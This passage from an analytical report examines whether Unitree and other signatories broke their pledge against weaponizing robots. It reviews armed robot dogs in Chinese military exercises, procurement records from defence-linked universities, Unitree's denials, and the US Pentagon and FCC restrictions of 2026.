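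Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for international rules on autonomous weapons, responded more warmly. In its *Robotics industry takes a stand*, Catherine Connolly welcomed the letter as a sign that industry recognised the danger. She also noted that the signatories could still work with armies and police on other kinds of robots. Hyundai Rotem, a sister company of Boston Dynamics, was developing a walking robot with "unmanned weapon systems" for counter-terrorism, and its press release said another of its military robots was based on Boston Dynamics' Spot. Boston Dynamics' designs may therefore help an arms maker in the same group even if Boston Dynamics never arms a robot.

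Connolly proposed a binding international framework to keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. Such rules might not restrict most of the robots described here. A critical post on Open Robotics' forum, *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, quoted the campaign's statement that it "is not seeking to ban weapons that operate under meaningful human control". A soldier aims and fires SPUR, and the Marines triggered their launcher by remote control, so both would probably remain legal. It is less clear whether the rules would allow the Onyx gun, which finds targets for a person to approve.

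The signatories can fairly reply that they never meant to disarm states. They described the danger as arming robots "widely available to the public", and they complained about individuals. A company can refuse to make weapons without opposing its country's army having them.

With this reply, however, the signatories concede that their objection is partly to who arms a robot. They warned that untrustworthy people could use robots to "invade civil rights" or to intimidate others, but police and soldiers can do both too. An armed robot is no less dangerous to the person facing it when a government owns it, although that person may have a better chance of redress afterwards. Public availability does not separate civilian robots from military ones either, since the Marines used a model that anyone could buy. The signatories also wrote of "nations" without distinguishing among them, so the clause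 gives the PLA the same latitude as the US Marines.

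## A signatory's robots in Chinese military exercises

In May 2024, nineteen months after Unitree signed the letter, Chinese state television showed PLA soldiers training in Cambodia with a robot dog that carried an assault rifle. Unitree's name was visible in the footage. The company denied any dealings with the armed forces. Whether Unitree broke its promise depends largely on how the PLA got the robot, which nobody has established.

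### Golden Dragon, May 2024

The joint exercise Golden Dragon opened on 16 May at a training base in Cambodia. Chinese troops brought two types of robot dog, according to *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024), in which the state newspaper Global Times summarized the television coverage. The smaller one weighed 15 kg and ran for two to four hours. A soldier steered it by remote control through a mock town, where it scouted the streets and sent back data. It could also plan its own route around obstacles. The larger one weighed more than 50 kg and carried a QBZ-95 assault rifle. It led an assault on a building where mock terrorists were hiding. Chen Wei, a soldier in the drill, said the robot could replace human teammates and "conduct reconnaissance and attack".

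A news-agency photograph, as well as Chinese television, provides evidence for an armed robot. It shows Cambodia's commander-in-chief at a demonstration of a robot dog with a gun, and Majumdar included it in *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat*, an article for the defence publisher Janes.

Global Times did not name the maker. The NZ Herald reported that Unitree's name was visible on the robot, which is better evidence than the resemblances observers relied on in the Russian cases. However, the Herald described a single remote-controlled robot that jumped, came to heel and fired a rifle, whereas Global Times said the small robot jumped and the large one had the rifle, so the name may have been visible on only one of them. Kharon, an investigative firm, identified the robots in the exercise as Unitree's B1, its larger industrial model, and Martina described a modified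 B1 firing a mounted rifle on Chinese state television. The armed robot was very probably a B1, but none of these reports established who had modified it.

### Later footage, and the robots that are not Unitree's

In April 2025 the PLA released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". A robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back runs beside soldiers and hits a target, and a close-up then shows the logo of Unitree's Go2, a cheap consumer model. Kharon called it the most explicit demonstration so far of Unitree's entanglement with the military. The logo is good evidence of which model was used, but it doesn't show whether Unitree supplied the robot to the military, since one bought in a shop would carry the same logo.

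That July, Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering posted pictures of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree dogs. One had a rifle, and the other fired a rocket across an athletics field and set a target alight. According to Kharon, state media said that students, staff and a military training team had developed the demonstration together. The local government and the technology company Huawei set up the college jointly and own it. The event is weak evidence about what PLA combat units own, but it does show that people at a civilian college could arm a signatory's robots, apparently without trying to hide it.

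Most of the armed four-legged robots in more recent Chinese footage are "robot wolves" made by a different company. China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms conglomerate, developed the roughly 70 kg Robot Wolf and first showed it in 2024, according to Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves*. In spring 2026, Kharon identified the manufacturer as Wuba Intelligent Technology, a subsidiary of the group. State television said the newest version could identify and aim at targets by itself, while a human decided whether to strike.

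Kharon did find a weak connection between Wuba and Unitree through Baweitong, a transport-data company that signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba in February 2026 and released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree in March. Sharing a business partner does not show that the Robot Wolf contains Unitree parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, had alleged a closer tie: a formal partnership between Unitree and Chongqing Jianshe, another company involved in the Robot Wolf. One of the committee's two sources was an article whose headline described the cooperation as speculation.

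Confusion between the two makers probably explains reports that armed Unitree robots took part in drills in Mongolia in 2026. The headline of Udinmwen's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* (2026) linked an armed version of Unitree's new wheeled model, the AS2-W, to those exercises. The drills took place in Inner Mongolia, which is part of China. CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) mentioned armed "robotic wolves", and *共铸和平利剑* (2026), a report in 中国青年报 (China Youth Daily), described the wolves covering the advance of Chinese infantry and drawing enemy fire so that drones could find targets. Neither report named the maker. The wolves were more likely the arms group's product, which is usually called the "robot wolf".

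Robots from both makers have been reported in the Himalayas. Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, traced the use of four-legged robots in the main Chinese army formations facing India, including those in Tibet and Xinjiang. In a March 2025 drill, modified Unitree robots were used for supply and scouting, while Robot Wolves carried the rifles. If this is typical, many of the Unitree robots near the border are unarmed, so the pledge does not cover them.

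Younten relied on state media and official PLA accounts, and acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify them. Some of the robot identifications are also doubtful. For a supply exercise in January 2025, Younten lists the Go2 in one place and "B1-class" robots in another. A more serious mistake is Younten's claim that Unitree "confirmed" supplying PLA formations through universities. The cited source, Kharon, reported no such confirmation. It wrote that Unitree had not answered its questions and that the PLA's source for the robots remained unclear.

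### What Unitree says, and what the procurement records add

After Golden Dragon, Unitree told reporters that it made its products for civilian use and did not sell to China's military. It also said that it did not have "any contractual or business relationship with any military-related parties". HongShan, one of its investors, said that if someone had obtained the robots independently from third parties, this was beyond the company's control.

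Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, quoted a further statement from August 2025, in which Unitree said it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. The statement addresses who fitted the weapons, but not who sold the robots or whether Unitree knew what the buyers wanted them for. Unitree (2026) still called itself civilian in a January 2026 clarification of its sales figures.

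The later statements warrant caution, partly because China introduced rules in March 2025 restricting what people may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the PLA's use of its robots, it could not legally disclose it. The company's silence in July 2025 is therefore hard to interpret. The May 2024 denial came before the new rules, so it deserves somewhat more weight, though China's older secrecy laws already applied.

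Procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 make the broadest part of that denial difficult to accept. Kharon reviewed them and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export-control lists. They included Harbin Institute of Technology, which the US government accuses of seeking American technology for Chinese missile programmes. Unless every sale went through a distributor, the records contradict Unitree's statement if "military-related parties" includes universities with military licences, but not if it means only the armed forces.

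In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, North University of China, which has a long history of weapons research, described a purchase of Unitree products as being for "weapon science and technology". The phrase may identify the department that bought the robot rather than a plan to arm it. The House committee cited a procurement notice for what appears to be the same purchase, and the notice's title refers to a "First-Class Discipline Construction Project" in ordnance science and technology, which looks like the name of an academic programme. Even so, the wording gave any seller who read it an obvious reason to ask how the robot would be used.

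### Military supply without an order

Charles Sun, a policy analyst who studies China, thinks Unitree "isn't really lying". Sun says the state can draw a company into military supply through a series of ordinary incentives, without giving it orders or asking for its consent.

China's industry ministry designated Unitree a "Little Giant", a status that gives specialised firms tax relief, subsidised finance and access to public buyers. Unitree received tax incentives of 75.9 million yuan (about $10.6 million) in the first nine months of 2025, according to its stock-market listing prospectus. Universities then became important customers, and research and education supplied 73.6% of the company's humanoid robot revenue over the same months. Some of these universities also work on weapons, and in 2017 the government directed them to do more defence research. In November 2025 the ministry appointed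 Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, as a vice chair of a national committee on humanoid robot standards, whose members include part of a defence conglomerate. These ties required Unitree only to accept the benefits, sell to lawful customers and take up the appointment.

This plausibly explains how a robot could reach the PLA without Unitree's agreement, but Sun does not trace any particular robot along that route. The revenue figure is for humanoids, while the robots in the footage are dogs. Sun also found no mention of the military in the prospectus and called the absence "itself the evidence", but a company with no military business would leave the subject out too. State support is not unusual in robotics either. Martina reported that the US Army had paid for some of the research on which Unitree based its most successful robot dogs.

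Sun's stronger point is that a maker finds it harder to see how people use its robots after a defence-linked university has bought them, so the best time to ask questions is at the sale. Incentives may have made such customers attractive, but nothing in Sun's account suggests that Unitree had to accept an order from a weapons department. If Sun is right, Unitree still bears some responsibility, though less than a willing arms supplier would.

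### Did Unitree break the pledge?

Kharon quoted the signatories as promising not to "enable others" to weaponize robots. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, they made the narrower promise that they "will not support others to do so".

If Unitree sold robots to the PLA knowing that soldiers would mount rifles on them, it broke its promise not to support weaponization. If its engineers also designed the gun mount or adapted the software to fire the rifles, it broke the more basic promise not to weaponize its own robots. The government-use clause would not excuse either breach. Selling the PLA unarmed robots to carry supplies would contradict Unitree's denial of any military business, but it would not necessarily breach the pledge.

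No public evidence proves that Unitree knowingly sold robots to the Chinese military. Proof would require a contract or delivery record that matches a robot in the footage, and evidence of what Unitree knew. YingYu Lin, an expert on the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, thought the April 2025 video reflected "mutual understanding" between the company and the military, an interpretation based on a visible logo.

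Selling to a defence-linked university without adequate review would fall under the customer-review clause, in which the signatories promised to examine intended applications "when possible". Unitree can argue that review is rarely possible at its sales volume. It sold 33,294 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and more than 18,000 of them in 2025, or about 50 a day, by Martina's figures. But Kharon, citing the Chinese outlet WallStreetCN, reported that nearly 30 Chinese universities had bought Unitree products over five years. A company could check a list that short quickly, and foreign governments had already published some of the names.

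The case for a breach is strongest here, but it is incomplete. The public records do not show what Unitree asked these universities, what they answered or whether it ever refused one. It is also unclear how many of the orders Unitree handled itself. Unitree might have reviewed these customers carefully and still approved the sales, since engineers at a defence university can study walking robots without arming them. No document connects a university's robot to one in a PLA exercise. Unitree could resolve some of this uncertainty by describing how it reviews such customers, but it did not reply when Kharon asked about its sales to military-linked universities.

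If the robots were resold without Unitree's knowledge, the company probably did not break the pledge. Resale would fit the company's earlier experience. After the Russian rocket-launcher robot appeared in 2022, Unitree said it could not trace the source of its Go1 and blamed resellers, according to SCMP's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*. Anyone can buy a Go2, including a soldier. Resale is a less plausible explanation for the B1, a large industrial machine with far fewer likely buyers, although a distributor or a university could have passed one on.

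Serial numbers and resellers' accounts would be the best evidence. Unitree might also have been able to locate some robots through a remote-access service. The House committee wrote that in March 2025 researchers had reported such a service, which was undisclosed, in Unitree's robots and found 1,900 of them connected to it. Locating a robot would not necessarily identify its buyer, however, and an army could keep its robots offline.

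Resale without Unitree's knowledge is also a weaker excuse for its later sales, because by June 2024 the company knew that the PLA had an armed version of one of its robots. The pledge did not oblige Unitree to investigate, but a company that meant to review its customers "carefully" would have had good reason to look more closely at defence-linked buyers from then on.

### American restrictions on security grounds

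The US government has since acted against Unitree without deciding whether it broke the pledge. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added the company to the Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Sun dated the listing to February, when the Pentagon published a similar list that included Unitree. But the Pentagon withdrew that version at once without explanation, according to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

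The legal test is much broader than the letter, because a company can meet it without arming a robot. The Pentagon may list a company that belongs to or has ties with the Chinese military, or one that contributes to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", the policy of joining civilian technology to military needs. Martina reported that the Pentagon called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The same update added the online retailer Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and two manufacturers of solar panels. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. In June 2027 the ban will extend to contracts that include their goods, with an exception for components. The list does not stop private American customers from buying from Unitree.

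The second measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve nearly all electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and quadrupeds, to its list of equipment it will not authorise. Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, explained that the concern was spying and sabotage, since a hostile state might watch through the robots or switch them off remotely. The ban applies to future models. China has threatened to retaliate, and its Washington embassy accused the United States of "market distortion and unilateral bullying".

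American officials had earlier been less wary. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from rules favouring American products to buy two Unitree robots, arguing that domestic makers could not supply enough robots of satisfactory quality. Martina could not establish whether the purchase went ahead. Boston Dynamics, a commercial rival of Unitree, told Congress that cheap Chinese robots could drive American companies out of the market.

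Neither measure has reduced Chinese investors' interest in Unitree. Its share offering in August 2026 was due to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, and China Daily reported overwhelming demand. The measures also don't enforce the letter, because both would apply to Unitree even if no one had ever put a gun on its robots. The FCC's rule covers robots made in any foreign country, so on its face it would also keep out new models that ANYbotics, another signatory, builds in Switzerland. It would not stop an American company from selling a robot dog armed with a rifle.
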